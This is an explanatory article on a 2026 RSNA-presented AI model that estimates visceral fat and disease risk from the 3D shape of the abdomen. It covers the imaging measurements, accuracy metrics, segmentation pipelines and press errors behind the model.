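# The AI model that predicts disease risk from body shape

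## What was reported and the terms needed to follow it

On 30 November 2026, a team of US physicians and researchers presented an AI model at the annual meeting of the Radiological Society of North America (RSNA) in Chicago. The model uses only the 3D outline of a person's abdomen to estimate how much fat surrounds their internal organs and their risk of several diseases. Ayis Pyrros, section chief of neuroradiology at Duly Health and Care in Illinois, led the work. *Using Only Body Shape, AI Model Predicts Disease Risk* (2026), RSNA's press release of the same day, lists heart failure, kidney disease and high blood pressure first among the conditions.

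The trade site Healthcare in Europe published the announcement at length as *AI model predicts disease risk from just the body shape* (2026). In it, Pyrros complains that doctors rely on weight, body mass index and waist size, which can't be used to distinguish muscle from dangerous belly fat. Pyrros says the new approach "gets close to CT-level body composition information from body shape alone". Body composition means how much of the body is fat, muscle and bone, and where each lies.

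The announcement contains two claims. The first is that the outline of the abdomen is enough to estimate much of what a CT scan would show inside it. The second is that people who would never get a CT scan could be screened this way, which would let doctors catch disease early. The study tested the first claim, using outlines taken from CT scans. Screening is still a goal, and the team has built a smartphone prototype with a 3D sensor as a step towards it.

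The team started with 23,479 abdominal CT scans of 18,701 patients. Software from the Opportunistic Screening Consortium in Abdominal Radiology (OSCAR), at the University of Wisconsin, labelled each point of each scan with the organ or tissue it belongs to, a step radiologists call segmentation. The team then extracted a skin mesh, a 3D model of the body's outer surface made of small connected polygons. A computer cut the mesh into horizontal slices and measured the width, depth and circumference of each, giving 165 numbers per scan. Those numbers, without the patient's age or sex, went into a multi-task neural network, which learns to predict several quantities at once. It predicts 10 CT biomarkers (quantities that a CT scan shows directly, such as the volume of fat around the organs) and the probabilities of 13 diseases. The team also ran the finished model on 24,913 other scans from Stanford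 University's Merlin dataset.

Pyrros's co-authors are Adam Flanders, Lydia Lagari, William Galanter, Muhammad Ahmed Chaudhry, Perry Pickhardt, John Garrett and Brian Layden. Pyrros is also the incoming chief AI officer of Lumexa Imaging, a Nasdaq-listed company that runs more than 185 outpatient imaging centers in 13 US states, according to Lumexa Imaging (2026). The company earns its money from scans. A cheap phone test could send more people to its centers for follow-up scans or replace some scans, and it is hard to guess which effect would be larger. The lead author will therefore soon work for a company with a financial interest in how the test affects demand for scans, which is relevant to Pyrros's statements about what the model could do for screening.

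### Two kinds of abdominal fat

Subcutaneous fat, the kind a person can pinch, lies between the skin and the muscle wall. Visceral fat lies deeper, inside the abdominal cavity and around the organs, where nobody can see it directly. A person can have a lot of one and little of the other.

Doctors worry more about visceral fat because it is more closely linked to later disease than body size is. Mass General Brigham's *AI body composition measurements can predict cardiometabolic risk* describes a study of whole-body MRI scans from more than 33,000 adults with no history of diabetes or cardiovascular events. Over a median of 4.2 years, both men and women with more visceral fat had a higher risk of diabetes and cardiovascular disease, beyond what body mass index and waist size would predict. RSNA's *AI Model Analyses Body Composition to Predict Health Risks* (2026) reports that people with high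 visceral fat had 2.26 times the risk of future diabetes of people in the middle of the range. "High" means more than one standard deviation above the reference average. AuntMinnie reported that the same research found the amount and quality of muscle also predict diabetes, heart trouble and death.

Both sets of results draw on the UK Biobank, a large British research cohort, so they should not count as independent confirmations. An older CT study points the same way. RSNA's *AI Abdominal Fat Measure Predicts Heart Attack and Stroke* (2020) covers 12,128 patients over five years. The area of visceral fat on their scans predicted heart attack and stroke, but body mass index had no association with either. These are all associations, which are enough for a model that only has to estimate risk but don't settle how much of the disease the fat itself causes.

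### Ways of measuring fat, and their price

A CT (computed tomography) scanner sends X-rays through the body from many angles and computes how strongly each small block of tissue absorbs them. Fat absorbs less than muscle, and muscle less than bone, so software can tell the tissues apart and measure how much of each there is. This works on scans that doctors ordered for other reasons. *Deep learning reveals relationships between muscle and adipose tissue* (Chaudhari, 2026) describes software that measured muscle, visceral fat and subcutaneous fat in 23,508 people who had routine abdominal CT scans. An abdominal CT typically delivers around 8 millisieverts of radiation, equal to two to three years of natural background exposure. That dose is acceptable for a patient with unexplained abdominal pain but hard to justify for a healthy person who only wants to know their visceral fat. In the United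 States the scan also costs from a few hundred to a few thousand dollars.

MRI (magnetic resonance imaging) uses a strong magnet and radio waves instead of ionizing radiation. Hydrogen atoms in fat and water give slightly different signals, which lets the scanner map fat and muscle in three dimensions. An MRI usually costs more and takes longer than a CT scan, and people with certain implants cannot have an MRI.

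DXA (dual-energy X-ray absorptiometry) passes X-rays of two energies through the body and uses the difference in absorption to calculate the amounts of fat, lean tissue and bone. The radiation dose is about a day of background radiation or less, and the scan is much cheaper than CT or MRI. Because the image is two-dimensional, fat under the skin of the belly and back overlaps with fat around the organs (visceral fat), so software has to estimate the visceral part. DXA also requires a visit to a clinic with a machine. Zhou, Charton and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond BMI*, count DXA among the gold standards for measuring body composition but consider it impossible to scale to whole populations.

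Measures that need only a scale and a tape are therefore appealing. One is body mass index (BMI), which is weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres. A man who weighs 97 kilograms and is 1.80 metres tall has a BMI of 97 / (1.80 × 1.80), or about 30, the usual threshold for obesity. A weightlifter and an untrained man of the same height and weight have the same BMI, because the formula does not account for what the weight consists of or where it sits on the body.

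Waist size is a better guide to where fat is, since it measures the abdomen itself. But the tape goes around skin, subcutaneous fat, muscle wall, organs and visceral fat together. Suppose two people have perfectly circular waists that both measure 100 centimetres. One has a layer of subcutaneous fat 4 centimetres thick, and the other has a layer of 2 centimetres. The space inside the layer is about 446 square centimetres for the first person and 608 for the second. If their muscles and organs take up the same room, the second person has about 160 square centimetres more visceral fat in that slice, a difference the tape can't detect. Researchers often set the threshold for too much visceral fat at about 100 square centimetres. In Chaudhari's data, the ratio of visceral to subcutaneous fat also rises in older adults, so the same waist size is likely to reflect different amounts of visceral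 fat at 35 and at 75.

Pyrros's complaint about simple measures therefore holds up, but the main flaw differs between them. BMI fails mostly because it doesn't separate muscle from fat, and waist size because it doesn't separate the two kinds of fat. The new model also uses only the outside of the body, so it can improve on a tape measure only if people who carry their fat in different places also differ in the full shape of the abdomen, including its widths and depths at many heights.

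### AUROC and R²

The study reports one kind of score for yes-or-no questions, such as whether a patient has heart failure, and another for amounts, such as how much visceral fat a patient has.

For yes-or-no questions, the score is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the chance that the model ranks a randomly chosen person with the condition above a randomly chosen person without it. Guessing gives 50%, and a perfect ranking gives 100%.

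Suppose the model ranks eight patients, three with heart failure and five without, from highest risk to lowest, and the order is ill, well, ill, well, ill, well, well, well. There are 3 × 5 = 15 ways to pair an ill patient with a well one. The first ill patient outranks all five well patients, the second outranks four, and the third outranks three. The ill patient ranks higher in 12 of the 15 pairs, so the AUROC is 80%, about what the model achieved for heart failure.

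An AUROC of 80% does not mean that the model classifies 80% of patients correctly. In this example, a doctor who followed up the three highest scores would find two of the three ill patients, miss the third and alarm one healthy person. The AUROC also depends only on the order of the scores, so halving every predicted risk would leave it unchanged, even though the risks would now be badly wrong.

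For amounts the usual score is R², the share of the variation between people that the predictions explain. As a formula,

R² = 1 − (sum of squared prediction errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average).

Suppose four patients have 2, 4, 6 and 8 litres of visceral fat. The average is 5, and the squared differences from it are 9, 1, 1 and 9, which add up to 20. The model predicts 3, 4, 5 and 8 litres. It is off by one litre for two patients and right for the others, so the squared errors add up to 2. R² is 1 − 2/20, or 90%. A model that predicted the average for every patient would have an R² of zero.

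R² depends on how much the patients vary as well as on the model's errors. If the errors stayed the same but the four patients had 4, 5, 5 and 6 litres, the squared differences from their average would add up to only 2. R² would fall to 1 − 2/2 = 0, even though the model would be no further off in litres. A high R² is therefore easier to reach in a group that runs from very lean to very obese than in a group of similar people. R² may differ between two sets of patients even if the model works equally well in both.

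### Two errors in the coverage

Some reports overstate how many scans the model was trained on. *New AI model predicts hidden disease risks from body shape* (Yesil, 2026) says the researchers used more than 48,000 CT scans, but the correct figure is 23,479. The larger number probably comes from the title of the conference presentation, which ends with "48,392 scans" and is cited in full in *Can AI-Enabled Volumetric Tissue Segmentation Be an Alternative to CT Biomarkers* (Hall, 2026). That total combines the 23,479 training scans with 24,913 scans from Stanford. *AI Is Getting Scary Good at Predicting Disease Risk* (Phelan, 2026) reports the two groups separately.

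This error matters because the Stanford scans were useful as a test only if the model had not learned from them. Testing a model on data from an institution that did not supply its training data is called external validation. It helps reveal whether the model has merely learned the quirks of one set of patients or scanners. If the team had trained on all 48,392 scans, it would have had no Stanford scans left for this test.

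The other error is in RuNews24.ru's *КТ и МРТ больше не нужны?* ("CT and MRI no longer needed?", 2026), which says that a standard photo of a person's silhouette, taken with an ordinary smartphone, is enough. The prototype relies on a 3D sensor, which captures the shape of the surface directly. An ordinary photograph records colour and brightness, and software has to infer depth from those. The US Food and Drug Administration has not cleared the prototype, and patients cannot get it yet.

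The mistake is easier to understand because Zhou and colleagues at Google did build a model, PhotoScan, that estimates body composition from smartphone images. They pretrained it on data from 35,323 UK Biobank participants, refined it on data from 677 newly recruited people and checked its estimates against DXA. PhotoScan is a separate project with different inputs and a different reference measurement, so its results are not evidence that Pyrros's model would work from a photograph.

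## The CT measurements the model learns to predict

During training, Pyrros's network received the outline of each patient's abdomen and measurements that other software had made from the same scan. If that software regularly overestimated visceral fat, the network would learn to overestimate it too.

### From density to volume

Radiologists call the small blocks of a CT scan voxels and express each one's absorption in Hounsfield units (HU), after Godfrey Hounsfield, the British engineer who developed the first commercial CT scanner. If μ is the absorption of the tissue,

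HU = 1000 × (μ − μ of water) / μ of water.

Water measures 0 Hounsfield units (HU), and air, which absorbs almost no X-rays, is about −1000. Fat absorbs roughly 10% less than water, which puts it near −100. Muscle is usually between 30 and 60, and hard bone can exceed 1000.

Visceral and subcutaneous fat have nearly the same density, so software has to tell them apart by position. In *Ratio of visceral-to-subcutaneous fat area improves long-term mortality prediction*, Liu, Kuchnia and colleagues (2025) used software that labelled every voxel between −274 and −49 HU as fat. It then fitted one contour around the outside of the body and another around the muscles of the abdominal wall. It counted fat between the two contours as subcutaneous and fat inside the inner one as visceral. In *Methodology for a fully automated pipeline of AI-based body composition tools*, Garrett, Pickhardt and Summers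 (2025) instead describe a neural network, trained on 9,077 scans, that assigns the two labels directly.

Once the software has labelled the voxels, it counts them to calculate volume. If each voxel measures 0.8 by 0.8 by 3 millimetres, or 1.92 cubic millimetres, and the software labels two million of them as visceral fat, the patient has 3.84 litres of it. For an area, the software counts the labelled voxels in one slice, and for a density it takes the mean or median HU of the voxels with a given label.

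Scans from different hospitals have slices of different thickness, so the software first converts them to 3-millimetre slices. It must also identify which part of the body each slice shows. Garrett and colleagues used a program trained on 800 unlabelled CT volumes to score each slice by its height in the body, then matched the scores to particular vertebrae. The usual place to measure fat and muscle is the third lumbar vertebra, L3, just above the navel. If the program picks the wrong slice, the measured areas of fat and muscle can be wrong even if the software labels every voxel correctly.

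### What the five groups measure

The ten biomarkers fall into five groups: fat, muscle, bone, liver and vascular calcification. RSNA's announcement does not list all ten, but Hall names subcutaneous, visceral and total fat. Total fat is the sum of the other two, so only two of the three are independent. The best guide to the other groups is the list of measurements that the Wisconsin software produces.

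*Longitudinal evaluation of intra-patient changes in computed tomography-based body composition measures* (Pooler, Garrett and colleagues, 2026) gives typical values for these measurements. The study used the Wisconsin tools on 15,616 adults who had two abdominal CT scans at least five years apart. The table shows the mean ± standard deviation at the first scan, when the patients' average age was in the early fifties.

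| Measurement | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Visceral fat area at L3 (cm²) | 218 ± 130 | 126 ± 101 |
| Subcutaneous fat area at L3 (cm²) | 194 ± 106 | 258 ± 137 |
| Muscle area at L3 (cm²) | 183 ± 36 | 130 ± 28 |
| Muscle density at L3 (HU) | 34 ± 14 | 29 ± 16 |
| Spongy bone density at L1 (HU) | 160 ± 48 | 170 ± 52 |

Men had far more visceral fat and women more subcutaneous fat. Within each sex, fat varied widely and muscle area varied much less. Visceral fat grew by an average of about 3 square centimetres a year in men and 2 in women, but individuals could differ greatly from the average. One woman's rose from 38 to 211 square centimetres between the ages of 36 and 47.

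The software measures both the area and the density of muscle. Density matters because fat can build up inside a muscle without making it smaller. Muscle is a little above 0 HU and fat is near −100, so the more fat a muscle contains, the lower its average density. In Pooler's patients, muscle density fell by about 1 HU a year in both sexes, while muscle area barely changed in women, so measuring size alone would have missed most of that decline.

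The bone measurement is the density of the spongy (trabecular) bone inside a vertebra, usually the first lumbar vertebra, L1. This bone thins earlier and faster than the hard outer shell, so its density is a useful sign of osteoporosis. Doctors often start to suspect the disease when L1 density falls to around 100 Hounsfield units (HU). Women who had their first scan between 40 and 59 lost 2.48 HU a year, compared with 1.70 for men of the same age. RSNA's *AI Succeeds at Opportunistic Screening for Osteoporosis* (2026) reports that AI can find low bone density on CT scans ordered for other reasons.

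The liver measurements are volume and median density. A healthy liver has a density of about 60 HU on a scan without contrast dye, and fat lowers the figure. Contrast dye, which radiologists inject to make organs and blood vessels stand out, raises it and can hide the fat. When an examination includes several series of images, the Wisconsin pipeline therefore prioritizes the one without dye. Pooler and colleagues corrected their bone, muscle and visceral fat densities for dye, and describe its effect on those tissues as small and predictable.

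Vascular calcification is the hard, calcium-rich plaque that builds up in artery walls. The software measures it in the aorta, the body's largest artery, with the Agatston score. It multiplies the area of the plaque in each slice by a factor that depends on the densest point, then adds up the results. The factor is 1 for a peak of 130 to 199 HU, 2 for 200 to 299, 3 for 300 to 399, and 4 for 400 or more. A patient with 20 square millimetres of plaque peaking at 250 HU in one slice and 10 square millimetres peaking at 420 HU in another would score 20 × 2 + 10 × 4 = 80. Two scans of the same patient can give rather different scores, because a plaque that peaks at 200 HU counts twice as much as an equally large one that peaks at 199.

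### OSCAR and the accuracy of its tools

The segmentation software comes from OSCAR, a consortium of university and private radiology practices. Its members study opportunistic screening, which means looking for diseases in a scan that doctors ordered for another reason. Perry Pickhardt and John Garrett, who co-authored Pyrros's study, are among the consortium's founders, according to the University of Wisconsin–Madison. AuntMinnie's *Abdominal CT has great potential for opportunistic imaging* reports that the university's own research collection covers 150,000 patients.

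Automation makes research on this scale possible. A person needs 15 to 30 minutes to segment one patient's scan by hand, according to the review *Artificial intelligence standardizes CT-based body composition analysis* (2026). OSCAR's pipeline took an average of 150 seconds per scan in a test on 1,242 kidney donors, and the fat step took less than a fifth of a second. At those speeds, segmenting Pyrros's 23,479 training scans would take about 41 days on one graphics processor, or about 5,900 to 11,700 hours by hand.

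The pipeline combines several models. The muscle model was trained on 21,084 examinations, the spongy bone model on 14,290 and the aortic calcium model on 7,879. For the liver and other organs, OSCAR uses TotalSegmentator, a free program that labels more than 100 structures and was trained on 1,204 examinations. The rest of the pipeline is not public, so outside researchers can't easily check the measurements behind Pyrros's model, although Pooler and colleagues mention that several organisations have licensed the pipeline for clinical use.

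Most published figures on OSCAR's accuracy are success rates, which measure how often the software produced a usable answer but give little indication of how close that answer was. Garrett and colleagues describe a review of 11,699 examinations in which at least one tool failed in 268, or 2.3%. In University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Opportunistic Screening Consortium in Abdominal Radiology (OSCAR) Project Wins at ISCT Meeting*, Garrett reported that the tools succeeded more than 96% of the time in an earlier test of more than 20,000 scans from hundreds of outside sites. These are good results for software that has to handle many types of scanner.

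The Dice score is the usual measure of how closely the software's labels match an expert's. It is twice the overlap between the two labelled areas, divided by the sum of those areas. If the software and the expert each mark 100 voxels as muscle and agree on 95 of them, the score is 2 × 95 / 200, or 0.95. *End-to-end automated body composition analyses with integrated quality control* (2021) reports that another group's tool scored 0.95 for muscle, 0.98 for visceral fat and 0.97 for subcutaneous fat. OSCAR uses different tools, though it would be surprising if they did much worse.

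Garrett and colleagues argue that developers should also test whether a tool's measurements predict what happens to patients, since a high Dice score doesn't guarantee that they will. The 2026 review reports some encouraging evidence from another program, DAFS Express, whose automated measurements gave nearly the same estimates of cancer patients' risk of death as manual ones.

The fat volumes also call for caution because they may come from a model that works slice by slice. Garrett and colleagues recommend a 3D model for any measurement of volume, because a slice-by-slice model can be slightly inconsistent from one slice to the next. The fat model they describe works slice by slice, and they use it to measure areas at L1 and L3. Pyrros's team produced volumetric segmentations, according to *AI model predicts disease risk from just the body shape*. The team may have used a newer version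 of the fat model. If not, its fat volumes probably contain some of this inconsistency, which would largely average out over a whole abdomen.

### How segmentation errors reach the model

Random errors in the CT measurements do limited damage. Suppose the software's measurement of visceral fat area has a random error with a standard deviation of 20 square centimetres. The variance of the error is 20², or 400, while the variance among the men in Pooler's study is 130², or 16,900, so the error makes up 2.4% of the total. Even a model that predicted each man's true visceral fat perfectly would then get an R² of 97.6% instead of 100%, because body shape can't predict random errors. With thousands of scans to learn from, the network would still find roughly the right relationship.

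Errors that always go in the same direction are worse, and most of the failures in the review of 11,699 examinations were of this kind. The software measured too much visceral fat and too little subcutaneous fat. A likely cause is that it draws the boundary between the two slightly too far out and counts some fat from under the skin as visceral.

A woman with the average values in the table has 126 square centimetres of visceral fat and 258 of subcutaneous fat. If the software misplaces the boundary between them and counts 20 square centimetres of subcutaneous fat as visceral, her visceral fat rises by 16% and her subcutaneous fat falls by 8%. The ratio of visceral to subcutaneous fat goes from 0.49 to 0.61, while her total fat stays the same. Of the three fat biomarkers, total fat is therefore the least sensitive to a misplaced boundary and the ratio is the most sensitive.

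OSCAR's pipeline checks for implausible results, but its limits are wide. For example, it accepts any visceral fat area up to 1,200 square centimetres, so it would not detect an error of 20. A network trained on such values would reproduce the error. If the same software also provided the reference values in a test, the predictions would agree with them and the error would not lower the score. To find the error, researchers would have to compare the values with expert labels or with another method such as MRI.

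The sides of very large patients can extend beyond the area that the scanner reconstructs, which cuts off part of the skin outline and some of the subcutaneous fat. The network could then learn to match a cut-off outline with a fat volume that is too low, and it would underestimate fat when a phone captured the whole body. Pooler and colleagues excluded scans with a limited field of view. It is unclear how many of Pyrros's scans had this problem, but it would affect the people with the most fat, who are an important group for screening.

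### Do these measurements predict disease beyond BMI?

Pickhardt and colleagues published one of the first large tests in 2020, in *Lancet Digital Health*. Ridley, in *AI unlocks screening potential of body CT exams*, gives the results. The 9,223 participants had no symptoms and had come for a CT-based colorectal cancer screening between 2004 and 2016. That makes them more like the intended users of a phone scan than ordinary hospital patients are. The researchers compared CT measurements with BMI and with the Framingham risk score, which estimates heart risk from facts such as age, blood pressure, cholesterol and smoking. These are the AUROCs for predicting survival:

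| Predictor | 2 years | 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| BMI | 54.6% | 49.9% |
| Framingham risk score | 70.0% | 68.8% |
| Aortic calcification and muscle density | 78.0% | 76.8% |
| The same plus liver density | 81.1% | 78.2% |
| The same plus visceral-to-subcutaneous fat ratio | 81.7% | 78.9% |

BMI predicted death within five years no better than chance. This may be partly because very thin and very heavy people both die earlier, a pattern that ranking people from low to high BMI can't capture. The comparison is also a little unfair to the Framingham score, because it is meant to predict heart disease and many people die of other causes.

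The bottom row matters most for Pyrros's model. Adding the fat ratio to the other measurements raised the AUROC by less than one percentage point. Fat would have contributed more if the researchers had added it first, because the measurements overlap. Even so, calcification and muscle density contributed most to the prediction in this study, and Pyrros's team found calcification hard to predict from body shape. A model that estimates visceral fat very well from the body's outline could still miss much of what makes a CT scan useful for predicting death.

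Fat mattered more in the other CT study from 2020, which had 12,128 patients. Kirti Magudia and colleagues in Boston measured fat and muscle in one slice at L3 and counted 1,560 heart attacks and 938 strokes over the next five years. RSNA reported that the quarter of patients with the most visceral fat had more heart attacks, even after the researchers adjusted for known risk factors. The quarter with the least visceral fat had fewer strokes.

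The number of heart attacks is strikingly high, though, at about 13 per 100 patients in a group with an average age of 52 and no earlier diagnosis of major heart disease. Either these patients were much less healthy than the general public, or the search of their records counted some events that were not new heart attacks. The link with visceral fat may well be real in either case, but I would not expect it to be the same size in healthy people.

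Liu and colleagues had far more data, from 138,169 patients at the University of Wisconsin followed for a median of 5.6 years after an abdominal CT scan. Of these patients, 28,392 died. They reported the results as hazard ratios. A hazard ratio of 2 means that, at any point during the study, surviving members of one group die at twice the rate of surviving members of the other.

The ratio of visceral to subcutaneous fat predicted death best overall, especially in young women. Among women aged 18 to 39, the quarter at highest risk had a hazard ratio of 3.32 compared with the quarter at lowest risk. The hazard ratio fell to 2.10 at ages 40 to 59 and to 1.34 above 80. For men, it was 1.64 in the youngest group and 1.10 at ages 60 to 79.

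Liu and colleagues always divided the risk in the highest-risk quarter by the risk in the lowest-risk quarter, whichever quarters those were, so the ratio could never be below 1. For visceral fat, the direction of the association changed with age. Young women with a lot of it died more often, while older patients with little of it were at higher risk. The study also did not adjust for BMI, so it alone can't show that CT adds information beyond what a scale and a measuring tape provide.

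The *Radiology* study of May 2026 used MRI scans of 66,608 people, 36,317 from the UK Biobank and 30,291 from the German National Cohort. The researchers used all the scans to work out what is normal for each age, sex and height, but only the British participants contributed to the disease results. They excluded 1,872 of these participants who already had diabetes or had suffered a heart attack or stroke, which left 34,445. The figure of 66,000 in the headlines is therefore about twice the number of people used to estimate risk.

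The 2.26-fold risk of diabetes in people with high visceral fat comes from this smaller group. RSNA also reports hazard ratios of 1.54 for major cardiovascular events in people with high fat inside the muscles and 1.44 for death from any cause in people with low muscle volume.

The analysis adjusted for age, sex and BMI category, and then also for race, alcohol, smoking, high blood pressure, blood pressure medication and past cancer. This is good evidence that internal fat and muscle provide information that BMI does not. But BMI categories are broad, so people with more visceral fat are probably also heavier than others in their category, and the adjustment would not fully remove the effect of weight. The three ratios are also the largest for their outcomes, chosen from five body measurements, so they would probably be somewhat smaller in a new group of people.

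Largely the same team, with Matthias Jung as first author, conducted the earlier study of more than 33,000 UK Biobank participants. Fat inside the muscles, like visceral fat, predicted diabetes and cardiovascular disease beyond what BMI and waist size predicted, according to Mass General Brigham. Low muscle volume was a strong predictor only in men. The median follow-up of 4.2 years is short for diseases that take decades to develop, and some participants may already have had early disease when they were scanned.

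Newer research looks at the quality of fat, including its density, as well as the amount. In the woman whose visceral fat grew from 38 to 211 square centimetres, its density fell from −68 to −95 HU. Density falls as fat cells fill up, because they hold proportionally less water, and as deposits grow, because they share fewer voxels with the denser tissue around them. RSNA's *AI Tool Measures Fat on CT to Spot Common Deadly Disorder* (2026) reports a significant link between fat quality on abdominal CT and the clinical stages of a disease. A link with the stage of an existing disease is weaker evidence than a prediction of new cases, because the disease may have changed the fat.

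In a large study, even a small difference can be statistically significant. Chaudhari compared 2,622 people with low back pain to 2,577 similar people without it. The ratio of muscle to abdominal fat was lower in the back pain group, with a p-value below 0.0001, but the difference explained only 0.4% of the variation between people. The two groups had the same amount of muscle for their height and the same ratio of visceral to subcutaneous fat. So even a condition that sounds closely related to muscle can be only weakly associated with these measurements.

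### Does visceral fat cause the disease?

In Liu's data, patients with the least subcutaneous fat had higher death rates in almost every age group, but this association probably isn't causal. Cancer and other serious illnesses make people lose weight, so low fat is often a sign that someone is already ill. A doctor deciding whether a patient should lose visceral fat therefore needs evidence about causes, not just associations.

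Genetics can help show whether visceral fat causes disease. Some people inherit gene variants that make them store more visceral fat. These variants are set at conception, so later illness or habits can't change them. If people with the variants also get diabetes more often, the fat is probably part of the reason. Researchers call this method Mendelian randomization because inheritance assigns the variants more or less at random, much as a randomized trial assigns treatments.

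*Advances in Metabolomics* (2025) sets out the three assumptions the method depends on: the variants must affect visceral fat, they must not share a common cause with the disease, and they must influence the disease only through visceral fat. The last is the hardest to defend, since a gene that increases visceral fat may also affect appetite, total body fat or how the body handles sugar.

Most of the genetic evidence suggests that visceral fat plays a causal role. The same review describes work by Yuan and Larsson, who used genetic data on 74,124 people with type 2 diabetes and 824,006 without it. They found evidence that 19 risk factors, including visceral fat, cause the disease. *Associations of Visceral Adipose Tissue, Circulating Protein Biomarkers, and Risk* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2022) linked genetically higher visceral fat to higher triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood, with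 an odds ratio of 1.263. *Mendelian randomization prioritizes abdominal adiposity as an independent causal factor* (Gagnon, Pelletier and colleagues, 2022) concludes that abdominal fat contributes to both liver fat and cardiometabolic disease.

Diabetes or its treatment can also change where the body stores fat. In *Transcriptome-wide association study-derived genes as potential visceral adipose tissue-specific targets*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2023) designed their analysis to test for effects in both directions. Their diabetes data have the same numbers of patients and controls as Yuan and Larsson's, so the two studies almost certainly share a dataset and should not count as separate confirmations.

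The case that visceral fat helps cause type 2 diabetes is fairly strong, because the genetic results agree with the MRI studies. It is harder to say how much of the risk comes from visceral fat specifically and how much from being overweight in general. Gene variants act over a whole lifetime, so a person who loses two litres of visceral fat at 55 may benefit less than the genetic studies suggest.

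## How the outline of the abdomen becomes 165 measurements

The network predicts the CT biomarkers from 165 numbers that come from the same scans but describe only the skin. Pyrros's team has not published a full account of how it produced these numbers. The best guide is an earlier paper by several of the same researchers, *AbdCTBench* (Chaudhry, Bedi and colleagues, 2026), which describes 23,506 abdominal scans of 18,719 patients. The RSNA study has only 27 fewer scans and 18 fewer patients, so the two collections are almost certainly the same apart from a few exclusions. Chaudhry's networks used pictures of the skin mesh instead of 165 numbers, but both projects needed the mesh first, and the team probably built it in much the same way both times.

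### From scan to skin mesh

The skin is the easiest boundary to find in a CT scan. Air measures about −1000 HU and everything in the body's outer layers measures above about −150 HU, so software can find the skin by detecting where the values cross a threshold between the two.

Chaudhry and colleagues could first shrink large scans to at most 256 voxels along each side. They then smoothed the scans to even out noise within each tissue while preserving sharp edges. Next, they applied the contour filter from VTK, a free graphics library. The filter treats eight neighbouring voxels as the corners of a small cube. If some corners are above the threshold and others below it, the surface must pass through the cube. The filter marks where the surface crosses the cube's edges and joins the marks into triangles.

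If the threshold is −300 HU and two neighbouring voxels measure −1000 and 0 HU, the filter places the surface 70% of the way from the first to the second. This makes the mesh more precise than the voxels.

A filter like this finds every boundary between air and tissue, including those around gas in the bowel, and can also pick up the scanner table. The team therefore removed small stray objects and smoothed what was left.

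Chaudhry's software traced the surface on the scan itself, while *AI model predicts disease risk from just the body shape* describes the newer meshes as coming from the segmentations. This could matter because researchers don't all label skin the same way. The labels in *Automated Muscle and Fat Segmentation in Computed Tomography* (2025) leave the skin out, but the paper mentions a public dataset whose labels count it as subcutaneous fat.

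If a mesh follows the edge of the fat and the skin is 2 millimetres thick, each slice is 4 millimetres too small in both width and depth, and its circumference is about 1.3 centimetres too small (2π × 2 millimetres). A network trained only on such meshes would adjust for the error, but a phone measures the outside of the skin, so its measurements would be larger than those used in training.

Outside researchers can't yet check these details. Chaudhry and colleagues announced an open release of the meshes and code, but it is still in preparation, according to the project page, Stanford University's *AbdCTBench* (2026).

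### From mesh to slices

The computer then cuts the mesh with planes that would be horizontal if the patient stood up. Each plane crosses the mesh's triangles along short lines, which join into a closed loop. The width of the slice is the distance between the loop's leftmost and rightmost points, the depth is the distance from front to back, and the circumference is the total length of the short lines.

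Width, depth and circumference are the only geometric features Pyrros has named. Three measurements on each of 55 slices would give exactly 165, but Pyrros said the measurements "include" these three, so there may be other features, such as the area of each slice, and fewer slices. The team has not published the full list of features or the spacing of the slices.

It has also not explained how it matches heights between patients, which may be the most important missing detail. If the slices sit at equal intervals between the top and bottom of the mesh, a scan that starts 5 centimetres lower will produce different numbers for the same body. Tying the slices to particular vertebrae would solve this for CT but not for phone scans, which don't show vertebrae.

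The 165 numbers contain far fewer than 165 separate pieces of information, because each slice is usually very similar to the ones just above and below it. *Deep Learning Enables Large-Scale Shape and Appearance Modeling in Total-Body DXA Imaging* (Bunnell, Cataldi and colleagues, 2025) describes whole bodies with 105 points, or 210 coordinates. In that study, 29 patterns of variation in men and 28 in women accounted for 95% of the differences in shape, and some of those patterns reflected how people held their arms and legs. The outline of the abdomen leaves out the limbs, so it probably varies in fewer ways.

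Even so, slices contain information that a tape measure misses. Suppose one patient's slice is an ellipse 36 centimetres wide and 22 deep, and another's is 32 wide and 26.7 deep. If a is half the width and b half the depth, the area is πab and the circumference is very close to

π(a + b) × (1 + 3h / (10 + √(4 − 3h))), where h = ((a − b) / (a + b))².

For the first patient, a is 18 and b is 11, which gives a circumference of 92.4 centimetres and an area of 622 square centimetres. For the second, a is 16 and b is 13.35, which gives the same circumference but an area of 671 square centimetres. A tape measure would give the same reading for both, although the second slice has room for 49 square centimetres more tissue. That is a third of the average visceral fat area in Chaudhry's dataset (147 square centimetres).

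A circle encloses the largest area for a given circumference. For a circumference of 92.4 centimetres, that area is 679 square centimetres, so the area of the second patient's slice is almost the maximum.

Circumference is still worth measuring alongside width and depth, because real slices are not perfect ellipses. A rectangle 36 centimetres wide and 22 deep would have a circumference of 116 centimetres and an area of 792 square centimetres. No abdomen is rectangular, but some are closer to it than others, and circumference helps to distinguish them.

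### How visceral fat changes the outline

*Spatiotemporal Recognition of Abdominal Wall Layers During Optical Trocar Entry* (2026) lists the layers a camera passes through when a surgeon pushes it into the abdomen. The first is subcutaneous fat, then a thin membrane, then the rectus muscle, which lies between two sheets of connective tissue. Behind the muscle are a little more fat and the peritoneum, the lining of the abdominal cavity. The bowel and the fat around it lie inside that lining.

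Subcutaneous fat lies outside the muscle wall, so gaining more of it thickens the outer layer but can leave the wall where it is. Visceral fat takes up room inside the wall and pushes it outward. The spine and pelvis stay in place, so the wall moves mainly forward, and the abdomen becomes deeper and rounder.

The difference is clearer when a person lies on their back, as patients usually do for a CT scan. Loose subcutaneous fat tends to slide towards the sides, which makes the abdomen wider and flatter. The muscle wall holds visceral fat in place, so the front of the abdomen stays high. The second patient in the example above has the shape doctors would expect from a lot of visceral fat, though the shape alone doesn't prove it.

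### Estimating visceral fat from depth

Researchers were already using this relationship in the 1980s. In *Total and visceral adipose-tissue volumes derived from measurements with computed tomography* (1988), Kvist and colleagues measured the fat of 17 men and 10 women on multiple CT slices and looked for simple body measurements that could predict it. Front-to-back depth between the third and fifth lumbar vertebrae predicted visceral fat volume with errors below 21%. Weight divided by height worked better for total fat, with errors below 11%. The equations held up in another 7 men and 9 women, though both groups were very small.

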